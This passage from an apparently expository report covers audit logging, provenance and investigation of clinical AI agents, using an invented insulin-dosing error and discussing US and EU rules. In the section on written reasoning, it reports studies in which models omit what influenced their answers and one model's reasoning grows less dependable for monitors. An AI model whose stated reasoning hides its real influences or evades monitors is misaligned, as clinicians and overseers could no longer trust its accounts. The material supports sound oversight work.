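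Suppose the patient has a severe low six days after the run. The access log shows that the agent looked for a kidney result, and the note records that it reviewed kidney function. An investigator with only those two records would probably conclude that the agent had been careful. If the engineers still had the trace, it would show how old the result was. The decision record would show which physician approved the rule and which version the agent applied.

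### What an investigator needs to find out

The required fields follow from the questions that someone will ask after an injury.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What started the run? | The event or schedule, the patient and the time |
| Which versions were in force? | The model, its standing instructions, the dosing rule, the tools and any checking software |
| What data did the agent retrieve? | Each value with its unit, source system and collection date |
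| What did it look for and not find? | The query, the systems it covered, and whether each search found nothing, failed or never ran |
| What happened to each proposal? | The proposal, every check with its result, and the release or refusal with a reason |
| Under whose authority did the agent act? | The person who approved this case, or the standing rule with its approver and approval date |
| What did the reviewer see? | The screen as it appeared, and the times of opening and decision |
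| What took effect outside the agent? | The other system's own confirmation and the resulting version of the order |
| Whom did the system call? | The recipient and the times of sending, acceptance and resolution |

The date of a laboratory result is easy to get wrong because there are at least three: when someone drew the blood, when the result entered the EHR, and when the agent retrieved it. Only the first shows how old the information is. If the log contains only the retrieval time, a nine-month-old result retrieved today will appear under today's date.

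A blank search result in the log can also mislead, because it can mean that the agent found nothing, received an error, or never searched the system. Software can record that a search never ran only if someone has listed the systems a complete search should cover.

The model's product name isn't enough to identify its version, because a supplier can change the model without renaming it. The log also has to identify the version of the checking software. *ClinGuard* stores a fingerprint of the exact build that produced each verdict, so that an auditor doesn't test a later build by mistake.

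If the clinic adds an approval step before the dose change, the log should record what the clinician saw on the approval screen, since the kidney result's date may have been in the EHR but not on that screen. The log should also record when the screen opened and when the clinician approved, because an approval after three seconds strongly suggests that the clinician didn't check the chart. A gap of ten minutes doesn't show that the clinician did check it, since the window may just have been left open.

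Finally, the connection may drop after the EHR accepts an order but before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent's log will then show a failure while the chart shows 22 units. If the software retries an instruction to "add 2 units", the dose could rise to 24. An investigator would need the EHR's confirmations to see that both attempts succeeded.

### Linking the steps

A busy clinic might have forty insulin runs under way at 18:02, each leaving entries in the EHR, the messaging system and the agent's software. To keep the runs apart, the agent's software creates a run identifier at the start of each one and attaches it to every entry, and the EHR and the messaging system have to store it. Otherwise an investigator must match entries by patient and time, and has to guess which entries belong to which run if two programs changed the same chart within a minute.

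Each entry also needs its own identifier and the identifier of the entry that led to it, because time order alone doesn't show which steps depended on which. In the insulin run, the agent ordered the follow-up test after it changed the dose, but both steps came from the same calculation. *ClinGuard* uses one identifier for the whole episode and another for each attempt at a step, so a rejected proposal and its revision stay separate.

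Different systems' clocks can disagree enough to reverse the apparent order of events. If the EHR's clock runs 20 seconds slow, the insulin order will seem to have changed before the agent read the glucose values. Medplum, which publishes documentation on health-record formats, recommends that systems that work together use a common time source, such as a network time server.

The agent needs its own EHR account, and the record of each order should name both the agent and the physician whose rule it applied. Letting the agent log in with a physician's account may be the quickest way to connect it, but the access log would then show that the physician changed the dose at 18:02, when she may have been at home, and nobody could reliably separate her orders from the agent's.

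Chains of agents make it harder to record who authorised an action. A physician might delegate to a planning agent, which passes the order to a second agent. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, notes that existing authorisation systems typically keep only the most recent caller, so the record would omit the physician and the planner. Tallam's design keeps the whole chain and gives each member less authority than the one before. In tests of its core software, the limits on authority held and the records allowed reconstruction in every trial, but a full test with a live agent has not yet been done.

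### Existing formats and their gaps

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for technical traces, already handles much of the linking. It divides a run into spans, each of which records the trace's identifier, its own and its parent's. Its conventions for generative AI add common names for details such as the model and the tool. Under these conventions, the text of prompts, replies and tool results is optional, partly because it can be sensitive. A clinic that leaves this text out will know that the agent looked up a kidney result and how long the look-up took, but not what the result was. The conventions also lack standard fields for clinical details such as the date of a blood draw or the approver of a dosing rule.

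HL7, which sets standards for health data, publishes FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records between systems. *Resource AuditEvent*, from the draft of FHIR's sixth release, defines an access-log entry that records who acted, on what, when, where and why. The actor can be software. An entry can also name the policy that authorised the actor and point to the order or plan behind the event. Changes to software and policy rules count as events too, so a clinic can log when a new dosing rule came into force.

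The format's main gap for agents is in how it records searches. HL7 advises systems to record the search request but not the response, to avoid copying sensitive data. It says that repeating the search will reveal the response. This may be enough for a privacy inquiry, but it can mislead an investigator in the insulin case. Suppose the outside laboratory's newer result reaches the clinic's EHR two days after the run. An investigator who repeats the search for the latest kidney result a week later will get the newer, worse value, and may conclude that the agent saw it and raised the dose anyway.

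An EHR that can show a chart as it stood at an earlier time avoids this problem. A log entry can also avoid it by pointing to the exact version of the result the agent received, without copying the value. An example from the Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform includes a reference to the record that a search returned.

The outcome field is also too coarse. Under Medplum's published definitions, "success" can include a partial result, such as an interrupted transfer of an X-ray study, because the difference doesn't matter for establishing accountability. But the log needs to show that difference if an agent received only four of a patient's seven medicines and treated the list as complete.

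A second FHIR format describes where data came from. HL7's *Resource Provenance* follows PROV, a general model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) with three parts. An entity is a thing, such as an insulin order, and an activity uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible, so in PROV and FHIR the term covers nurses and physicians as well as software. HL7's *AuditEvent mappings* explains that FHIR records can be converted to PROV, which would let general-purpose tools trace them.

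A single Provenance record for the dose change could link the new order to its sources, the glucose readings and the kidney result. It could also name the insulin agent as the actor and the physician as the person it acted for. The fault would then be easy to find, because one of the links leads to a result from January.

Each Provenance record has to point to data that an activity created, changed or removed, so it is a poor fit for a search that found nothing. An earlier release allowed software to act on behalf of other software, but the draft limits it to acting for a person or an organisation. The record for the second agent in a chain could therefore identify the physician but not the planner that passed the agent the order. HL7 also lets a server ignore provenance details that arrive in the header of a new order, so a clinic has to test whether its EHR keeps them.

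### Records designed for agents

*ClinGuard* comes closer to covering the investigator's questions. Its decision record contains the trigger, a snapshot of the data with links to its sources, the policies and their versions, the options considered and rejected, the verdict, the required approvals and the action's outcome. In a published example, an agent tries to send a referral packet to a skilled nursing facility. The record shows that the packet lacked a mandatory screening form, that the validator sent it back for revision and that a case manager's approval was still pending. It also gives the reasons against two facilities. One had unverified capabilities, and the other was outside the patient's insurance network.

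In the same example, one of the data links is a search for the patient's latest creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, but the record gives neither the value nor the collection date. An investigator would have to open the stored snapshot to find them. The framework calls for a timestamp on every claim, so the designers could add the date without changing their approach. The listed fields also don't include what the approver's screen showed or how long it was open.

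The researchers implemented the decision record and ran it on old hospital data. None of their test transactions was approved, so the records cover only proposals that the validator returned or blocked, and the tests never used the fields for a completed action. The researchers also report no trial in which an investigator used the records to reconstruct a case.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes recording events in an "Action Provenance Graph" instead of a list. The graph connects prompts, plans, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and outcomes, along with human approvals and refusals. Each tool call is cryptographically signed. An investigator could trace the message to the insulin patient back to the kidney result, or start from the kidney result and find everything that relied on it. The graph does not establish whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects how it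 reached its answer.

Khan and colleagues plan to test AGENTSAFE on 50 to 100 scenarios but report no results. The planned measures include the share of attacks the system blocks and how reliably people can interrupt it. None measures whether an auditor can work out from the graph what happened, even though this is the graph's purpose.

Xu and colleagues specify an audit layer for the Clinical Harness that would record user identities, software and rule versions, outputs, clinicians' actions and hashes of the input data. A hash can confirm that a saved kidney result is the one the software used, but nobody can read the result or its date from it. The clinic therefore also has to keep the input or a reference to a version that the EHR will preserve. Xu and colleagues also warn that an audit trail can be complete but unusable.

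### The insulin run with and without provenance

The invented log below is short enough for a clinician to read and still shows the fault. The agent ran on 14 October 2026, after the patient's third fasting reading arrived. It applied version 3 of the dosing rule, which a physician had approved on 10 March. Kidney function appears as eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. The full log would also contain the patient's identifier and the software versions.

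| Entry | Parent | Time | Action | Data and source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trigger | 18:02:04 | Read fasting glucose | Home meter, 12–14 October: 142, 151 and 139 mg/dL | Found three readings |
| 2a | Trigger | 18:02:06 | Searched for latest kidney result | Clinic EHR: eGFR 71, blood draw on 12 January 2026 (275 days old) | Found one result; did not search outside laboratories |
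| 2b | Trigger | 18:02:08 | Fetched medicine list | Clinic EHR: last update 3 June 2026 | Received full list of four medicines |
| 3 | 1, 2a, 2b | 18:02:11 | Applied dosing rule | Average 144, lowest reading 139 | Proposed 22 units |
| 4 | 3 | 18:02:15 | Changed insulin order from 20 to 22 units | Order version 7 | EHR confirmed version 8; release under standing rule, no approval for this case |
| 5 | 3 | 18:02:17 | Ordered follow-up test | Dosing rule, version 3 | EHR accepted order; blood draw due 21 October |
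| 6 | 4 | 18:02:20 | Sent patient the new dose | Order version 8 | Message delivered, not yet opened |
| 7 | 1–6 | 18:02:24 | Wrote chart note | Entries 1–6 | EHR saved note |

Entry 2a shows an investigator the age of the result and the limits of the search. It can't show that a newer result exists, because the agent never had access to one, but it gives the investigator a reason to ask the outside laboratory.

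Without the sources, dates and links, the log of the same run looks like this:

| Time | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 18:02:04 | Read fasting glucose | Success |
| 18:02:06 | Checked kidney function | Success |
| 18:02:08 | Checked medicines | Success |
| 18:02:11 | Applied dosing rule | Increase of 2 units |
| 18:02:15 | Changed insulin order | Success |
| 18:02:17 | Ordered follow-up test | Success |
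| 18:02:20 | Messaged patient | Success |
| 18:02:24 | Wrote chart note | Success |

Each line is accurate in that the software did what it was built to do. But a run that used the previous week's kidney result would produce the same eight lines, so nobody could tell the safe run from the dangerous one from the log.

The fuller log also helps other patients. Once the clinic understands the fault, it can search for every dose increase that followed a kidney result more than, say, six months old, and contact those patients the same day. With the shorter log, staff would have to open every chart and work out which result was available at the time of the run.

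### Detecting changes to the log

After an injury, someone who fears blame might want to change "12 January" in entry 2a to "12 September". Append-only storage makes this difficult because it accepts new entries but doesn't let users edit or delete old ones. Staff correct a mistake by adding a new entry, and the original stays in place. An administrator who controls the storage may still be able to bypass this restriction, so a tamper-evident log also links its entries with hashes.

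Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function and n is the entry's position in the log. If someone changes the date in entry 2a, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2b. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch, unless the forger has also recalculated every later hash.

A forger with full access can rebuild a chain of log entries quickly. In bench tests, *ClinGuard* verified a chain of 100,000 entries in about two thirds of a second, and rebuilding one should take a similar amount of time. *ClinGuard* acknowledges that a privileged insider could cut off the end of the chain, or replace both the log and the software that checks it.

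The log also needs safeguards against tampering. The validator signs each entry with a cryptographic key, the entries go into write-once storage, and the institution's oversight staff have a read-only copy. At regular intervals, the system also publishes the latest hash to a witness outside the operating team's control. If anyone then rewrites an earlier entry, the resulting hash will no longer match the witness's copy. Entries made since the last publication lack this protection, so a clinic that publishes once a day relies on the other safeguards for up to a day's entries.

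The agent should be able to add entries to the log but not change them. The vendor shouldn't hold the only copy, since the vendor may be at fault. *ClinGuard* keeps its log inside the hospital, which protects patients' privacy, but the hospital may also face a claim after an injury. The witness should therefore be independent of both the vendor and the hospital. The witness needs only the log's hash, so it doesn't have to see patient data.

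None of this guarantees that an entry is accurate. If the software had recorded the kidney result as "current" in the first place, the hash would protect that error just as well as a correct date. A valid chain can also be incomplete, because an event the software never logged leaves no break in it.

One protection against missing entries is to authorise only steps that can be logged, as ClinGuard does. Another is to compare records from separate systems. HL7 expects every system involved in an event to record it, and treats missing or conflicting entries as a sign of a problem. If the EHR shows 212 insulin changes by the agent's account in a week and the audit log contains only 211, staff can tell that a record is missing and identify the patient from the EHR entry.

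## What a log can and cannot establish after an error

After an injury, people want to know what happened, why the system did it, and who is answerable. A complete and unaltered log establishes most of what happened, because it records what data the agent retrieved and what it changed. It can show that a dose followed from a rule and three glucose readings, but it only partly explains why the system acted, because a language model's contribution to a decision is a calculation over billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of reasons. The log helps establish who is answerable only if someone recorded before the run who had approved the rule and who was responsible for each check.

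### Investigating the insulin run

Suppose the patient in the example has severe hypoglycemia on 20 October 2026, six days after the agent raised the dose to 22 units. The investigator should first ask the clinic and the vendor to preserve their records, since technical traces may expire within weeks. The investigator should then establish what harm occurred and when. An ambulance crew measured a glucose of 38 mg/dL at 04:10, and the EHR shows that the order for 22 units was in force at that time.

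Neither record shows how much insulin the patient injected. The agent's message was still unopened when the run ended, so the patient may have stayed on 20 units, in which case the dose change didn't cause the low blood sugar. Finding out would require asking the patient or family, or checking an insulin pen that records doses. The patient or family may also know whether the patient had skipped dinner or drunk alcohol, which can contribute to low blood sugar at either dose.

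If the patient did inject 22 units, the investigator works back from the message through the linked log entries. The message matches the order, and the order matches the proposal. The average was 144 mg/dL, and version 3 of the rule calls for two more units at that level. The investigator then checks the data. The three readings match the home meter's memory, and the pharmacy confirms the medicine list, but the kidney result the agent used, an eGFR of 71, was 275 days old. When asked, the outside laboratory reports an eGFR of 31 from 22 September.

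*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. The insulin run doesn't fit this definition well. The kidney look-up is the first entry with a misleading value, but it ran exactly as the clinic had configured it. Someone made the mistake months before the first log entry, by leaving outside laboratories off the list of systems to search.

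The investigator then asks which checkpoint or trigger should have stopped the run. Perhaps the clinic had no limit on how old kidney results could be, or had one that mistakenly used the import date. Perhaps the limit worked but nobody took the case, or a clinician released the order anyway. The patient receives the same dose in all four situations, but the clinic would need a new rule, a software repair, a staffing change or a better approval screen, respectively.

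Finally, the clinic looks for other patients affected by the same fault. A searchable log is most valuable here, because the first patient has already been hurt but others may still be injecting too much. Suppose staff find that the agent raised the dose for 36 of the clinic's 200 patients based on kidney results more than six months old. They can call those 36 first, then ask outside laboratories for newer results on everyone else whose dose the agent raised.

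The same search can test the explanation. If severe lows were just as common after dose increases based on recent kidney results, the old results might not be the cause. With so few patients, however, only a large difference between the two groups would be meaningful.

A person can read a seven-step run in an afternoon. Other agents' runs contain dozens or hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing them by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. Software can narrow the search, although it is often wrong about the exact step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), language models examining failed runs identified the right step in roughly 4% to 26% of cases, depending on the method and the set of runs. A newer method, *FALAT* (2026), reached 46.0% on algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% on hand-crafted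 ones. Its wrong answers were typically within a few steps of the right one, which is close enough to suggest where a person should start reading.

### A speaker mix-up traced to one prompt

Few investigations of clinical agents have been published, and one of the best documented concerns an error by Hyperscribe, an agent from the EHR company Canvas Medical that turns audio of a patient's visit into chart updates. One clinician complained that it had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8 of 107 user comments from September to December 2025 concerned mix-ups between speakers.

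Hyperscribe works in four stages. It converts audio to a transcript with speaker labels, the transcript to instructions such as "record this diagnosis", each instruction to structured details, and those details to a command that changes the chart. The team traced the mix-up to the second stage, where the prompt was vague about who was speaking. They revised that prompt to have the model distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members, and did not change the prompts for the other stages.

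Several features of the design made this possible. Each stage produces output in a fixed structure, so an investigator can compare what went in with what came out. When audit logging is on, the system labels every model call with its stage and records the prompt, the response, the timing and the model's settings. The agent can issue only predefined chart commands, which limits the kinds of error it can make. The patient's full chart enters only at the fourth stage, so if an old diagnosis that nobody mentioned during the visit appeared in the new note, an investigator would look there first.

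After the changes, comments about mix-ups fell to two. However, the team had also changed the first stage by switching to a speech-to-text service that was better at recognising speakers, so the drop can't show that the new prompt solved the problem. The saved transcripts could help separate the two explanations. The speech-to-text service was at fault if a transcript labelled the speakers wrongly, and the second stage was at fault if the labels were correct but the resulting instruction still assigned the father's illness to the patient.

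Hyperscribe's logs did not explain every error. Shah and colleagues list "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" among the complex problems that needed further research. Data from one patient in another's chart could do more harm than a confused family history, and the paper reports no solution. Canvas Medical funded the clinicians' evaluation work, and its staff developed the system and helped write the paper, so the account is a vendor's description of its own repair. Still, it gives enough detail for a reader to notice the second change.

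### Running the agent again

If the log leaves doubt about why the agent acted, investigators can run the agent again, but the model may not give the same answer even on the same data. The replay has to use the data saved from the original run. It also has to use a copy of the system that can't reach the live EHR, because otherwise it could change the patient's dose a second time.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates the probability of every possible token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical text.

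Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, showed that a model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. The researchers sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

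The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may change. The insulin agent's output at 18:02 may therefore have depended on how many other people were using the same server.

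Engineers can make a model give the same answer to the same request by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers this way, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. A later version, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), cut the average slowdown to about 34%. A clinic that rents a model over the internet can't install such software on the vendor's servers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's responses.

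Differences in an agent's actions matter more to a patient than differences in its wording. For *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same results and a temperature of 1.0, a common default that allows more variation. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the details given to each tool scored 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The varying details rarely spoiled an office task, where one search phrase may work as well as another, but the details in an insulin order include the number of units.

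A replay that comes out right doesn't show that the original run was right. If a fault appears in 8 of every 1,000 runs, an investigator who replays the case 100 times has about a 45% chance of never seeing it.

The clinic could also feed the model's saved responses back into the surrounding software to check whether a new age limit would have stopped the insulin order. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) notes that reusing responses in this way can make a run repeatable. This test does not show how the model would respond, because the model never runs.

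When a vendor retires a model, the clinic can no longer replay a case, even approximately. The successor's behaviour on the old case is weak evidence of how the retired model behaved. Hyperscribe's evaluation scores rose sharply when its underlying models changed, which suggests how much a successor can differ. A patient may bring a claim years after an injury, by which time the vendor may have withdrawn the model. A clinic can reduce this risk by using an open model and keeping a copy, or by negotiating continued access for investigations. Otherwise it has to rely on what it logged at the time.

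### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can keep this text. For the insulin run, it might read "kidney function is normal, so the increase is safe". Experiments show that models often leave out what influenced them, so an investigator cannot be sure that this was the reason for the increase.

Researchers usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates also depend on how they are measured, as three ways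 of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

What a log can establish also depends on which text the clinic keeps. Some models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a keyword count that found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A log of final answers alone would miss most of these acknowledgements. The count is a crude measure, though, because a text can mention a hint without stating that the model followed it.

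Medical questions give similar results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did about half the time. The researchers also blanked out the information behind one stated reasoning step at a time, and the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. A step may still have mattered when the answer stayed the same, because a diagnosis that rests on five findings may survive the loss of any one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the faithfulness of reasoning the clearest gap in clinical evaluation, and notes that the Afolabi study was small and used only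 multiple-choice questions.

Newer models' reasoning will not necessarily be easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less dependable for monitoring than its predecessor's. This assessment was based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitors.

Written reasoning is still useful as a lead. If it includes "the kidney result is from January, but the readings are high", the investigator has good reason to think that the date reached the model, and can confirm this in the saved input. If the date isn't mentioned, it may or may not have affected the model's decision. If the stated reason for the increase is normal kidney function, the agent might have raised the dose even without that result. Khan and colleagues list a related risk, "false legibility", in which an oversimplified justification misleads both the clinician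 and the patient.

Asking the agent afterwards why it raised the dose provides even weaker evidence. The model has no memory of its earlier calculation, so it writes a new explanation from whatever text the investigator supplies.

### Changing one input at a time

Changing the kidney result and rerunning the agent is a better test of whether the result mattered. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) applied this method to six models, using 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%), so a correct answer does not guarantee that the stated reasons produced it.

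A second model's agreement is not much of a guarantee either, because pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. Bolla and colleagues describe their test as measuring how the output responds to a change, which does not reveal how the model works internally. Deleting part of a question can also make it less coherent, and the model may fill the gap from general medical knowledge.

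A model's output can vary even when its input stays the same, so the investigator needs unchanged repeats for comparison. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a small model at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats and 57% of runs with altered wording. Without the result for exact repeats, a reader might attribute all of the variation to the new wording.

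For the insulin case, the investigator could run the agent 50 times with the January kidney result and 50 times with the September one, keeping everything else the same. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| Dose increases with January result (eGFR 71) | Dose increases with September result (eGFR 31) | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 3 of 50 | The agent would usually have held the dose if it had found the newer result | Search outside laboratories |
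| 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | The agent raises the dose whatever the kidney result | Add a kidney condition to the rule |
| 30 of 50 | 28 of 50 | The agent's decision varies, and the kidney result has little effect | Take the decision away from the model |

The second outcome is quite possible, because the approved rule has no condition about kidney function. The investigator would then have found a real fault in the look-up, but fixing it would not have protected the patient. A clinic that stopped investigating at the first wrong input would connect the outside laboratory, close the case and continue to raise doses for people with failing kidneys.

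The investigator could also keep the value at 71 and change only its date. If the agent behaves the same with a result from last week as with one from January, it is ignoring the result's age, so separate software has to enforce the limit.

These tests need the original model, or one that behaves like it. They show how the agent tends to act on this case, but can't prove what it did on 14 October. They also can't establish whether the patient would have had the low on 20 units, which is a medical question.

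### Who is answerable

Several parties could be at fault for the patient's low. The physician approved a dosing rule that didn't account for kidney function. The clinic connected the agent only to its own EHR and set no limit on how old the data could be. The developer may have known that the agent ignores dates, or may have supplied a screen that doesn't display them. Courts generally judge a clinician by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own arrangements, and a developer can be liable under its contract or the law on defective products. The details differ between countries and states.

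Yang and colleagues argue that responsibility is easier to locate when a tool has one narrow function than when harm comes from an interaction between the model's design, the local set-up and the way clinicians use it. In the insulin case, for example, the rule, the search and the missing age limit caused harm only in combination.

The log can show that a named physician approved version 3 of the rule on 10 March and that nobody approved the individual dose. It can't show who was supposed to decide which laboratories to search, unless the clinic assigned that duty in writing. After an injury, everyone involved has a reason to remember the duty as belonging to someone else. Yang and colleagues propose a framework whose outputs include a map of the chain of accountability, but they present the framework as a viewpoint that still needs testing in practice.

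Lawyers in malpractice cases already request EHR audit trails to find out when a clinician opened a test result, or whether someone edited a note after the patient was hurt. If a note records that a physician reviewed a scan in the morning, but the trail shows that nobody opened it until the next day, the note loses much of its value as evidence. The trail can also support a physician who did look in time. But opening a result doesn't prove that anyone read it, and a physician who never opened it may have heard it from a colleague by telephone. With an agent, an entry may show only that software fetched the result. How courts will treat agents' logs is still largely unknown.

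A signature can mislead in the same way. Suppose the clinic had required approval for each dose change, and a nurse practitioner had approved this one. Hers would be the only human name on the decision, and the hospital and the developer could both cite her approval. But if the screen had shown "kidney function reviewed" with no date, she would have had no real chance to notice the fault. Critics of human approval object that it can move the blame to the person with the least power over the system.

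The objection is reasonable because clinicians often miss errors in AI output, as most of the physicians did in the simulated inbox study. When most competent colleagues would have made the same mistake, the fault probably lies more with the task than with the person. But if clinicians were never responsible for what they approved, they would have less reason to read it first. A nurse practitioner who releases a dose in two seconds, with the date in red on the screen and time to check it, had a chance to intervene.

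To tell these situations apart, an investigator needs the log's record of the screen and must also find out how many other approvals were waiting and whether she could hold the dose without special permission. The clinic's tests with planted faults can also help. If its clinicians missed 70% of the faults, the hospital knew before the injury that its approval step was weak, and it would be hard to blame only the person who signed.

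## What the law requires and how much more to log

When the insulin agent ran on 14 October 2026, the EHR already held the kidney result and the date of the blood draw, 12 January. The agent relied on this old result when it raised the dose. That was the fact most easily lost to an investigator, and none of the US and EU rules described here clearly required anyone to record it.

### HIPAA and the audit-control standard

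The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on health data privacy. Its Security Rule binds most healthcare providers and insurers, and companies that handle electronic patient data for them. The text is in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), current to June 2026. The audit-control standard, section 164.312(b), is a single sentence requiring mechanisms to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use such data. Another provision requires procedures for regularly reviewing audit logs and access reports.

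The rule doesn't list the fields a log must contain or define "regularly". When organisations choose security measures, they must consider their size, technical capabilities, the cost, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks. A small clinic may therefore keep simpler logs than a large hospital, but it must still keep logs. Prakash and colleagues note that HIPAA prescribes no controls specific to agents, and that tool-call logs and records of policy decisions have no standard form.

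Under the rule, only people and programs with access rights may open a chart, and each user must have a unique identifier. But the rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", which may or may not include an agent. This wording supports giving the agent its own account but doesn't clearly require it.

HIPAA would not have required the clinic to log the date of the kidney result. An entry showing that the agent's account opened the result at 18:02 would probably have been enough. HIPAA's Security Rule protects data from misuse, and its definition of a security incident covers unauthorised access, use or modification of information, and interference with a system. The agent had permission to read the result and change the order, so the mistaken dose was not a security incident and the clinic had no duty to document it as one.

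Section 164.316(b) requires organisations to keep their security policies and procedures for six years, along with a written record of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires them to document. Whether this includes the logs themselves is debatable. Petronella, a company that sells log monitoring, advertises six-year retention of logs under this section. A reference page, *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*, explains that the Security Rule does not specify which events to log or what to retain.

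The wording supports the narrower reading. The audit-control standard requires organisations to "record" activity, while the provision on security incidents requires them to "document" incidents and their outcomes. A clinic's logging policy and its write-up of a security incident therefore fall under the six-year rule, but the daily log entries probably don't. A cautious clinic might still keep the entries that long, because a regulator could take the broader view and the log is the obvious proof that the controls worked. Even under the broader view, the clinic would have to keep only what it had logged.

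### Certified health records

Federal certification criteria for EHRs are more detailed than HIPAA. Under the criteria in force in 2025, a certified EHR had to record who did what to which patient's data, and when, using synchronised clocks. Logging had to be on by default. The EHR could not let anyone overwrite or delete log entries through the software, and it had to be able to detect alterations. Certification is voluntary for developers, but Medicare's payment rules give hospitals and clinics a strong reason to buy certified products. Federal officials proposed in December 2025 to remove many of the programme's criteria, so a clinic needs to check which ones still apply.

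These criteria would not have ensured that the missing fact was logged either, because they apply to the EHR and not to an agent that another company connects to it. An investigator with only the EHR's log would have to infer that the agent used the January result to set the dose.

### Software that acts is usually a medical device

Some software that advises clinicians falls outside regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four legal conditions for this exclusion:

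- The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The guidance is not binding, but the conditions are law. The insulin agent fails the third condition because it selects a specific dose and puts it into effect without a professional deciding on that case. It also sends the dose to the patient, and FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. In the guidance's closest example, FDA says that a calculator that helps a patient work out an insulin dose before a meal is a device.

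A version at level A1, which suggests a dose to a physician, is harder to classify. FDA generally regards a specific treatment directive as failing the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For this patient, a physician might reasonably choose 22 units or stay at 20, so a tool that offered only 22 might not qualify for that exception. The guidance gives no example of an agent that prepares an order for one-click approval or places the order itself.

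The guidance's advice on independent review nearly covers the missing fact. FDA recommends that advisory software identify its inputs and alert the professional to missing or unexpected values. In one example, a tool for chronic lung disease shows the date of its step-count measurement. An insulin tool that followed this example would show the physician that the kidney result came from January.

However, this advice concerns what a professional can see and doesn't require anyone to save that information. It applies to software whose developer wants to stay outside device regulation. Once an agent acts and becomes a device, other requirements apply, which the guidance does not set out. FDA could ask for a log with dated inputs when it reviews a particular product, but the guidance does not generally require one.

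### The EU's logging duties start in 2028 for medical devices

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains explicit logging duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks, monitor the product after its release and monitor its operation.
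- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise.
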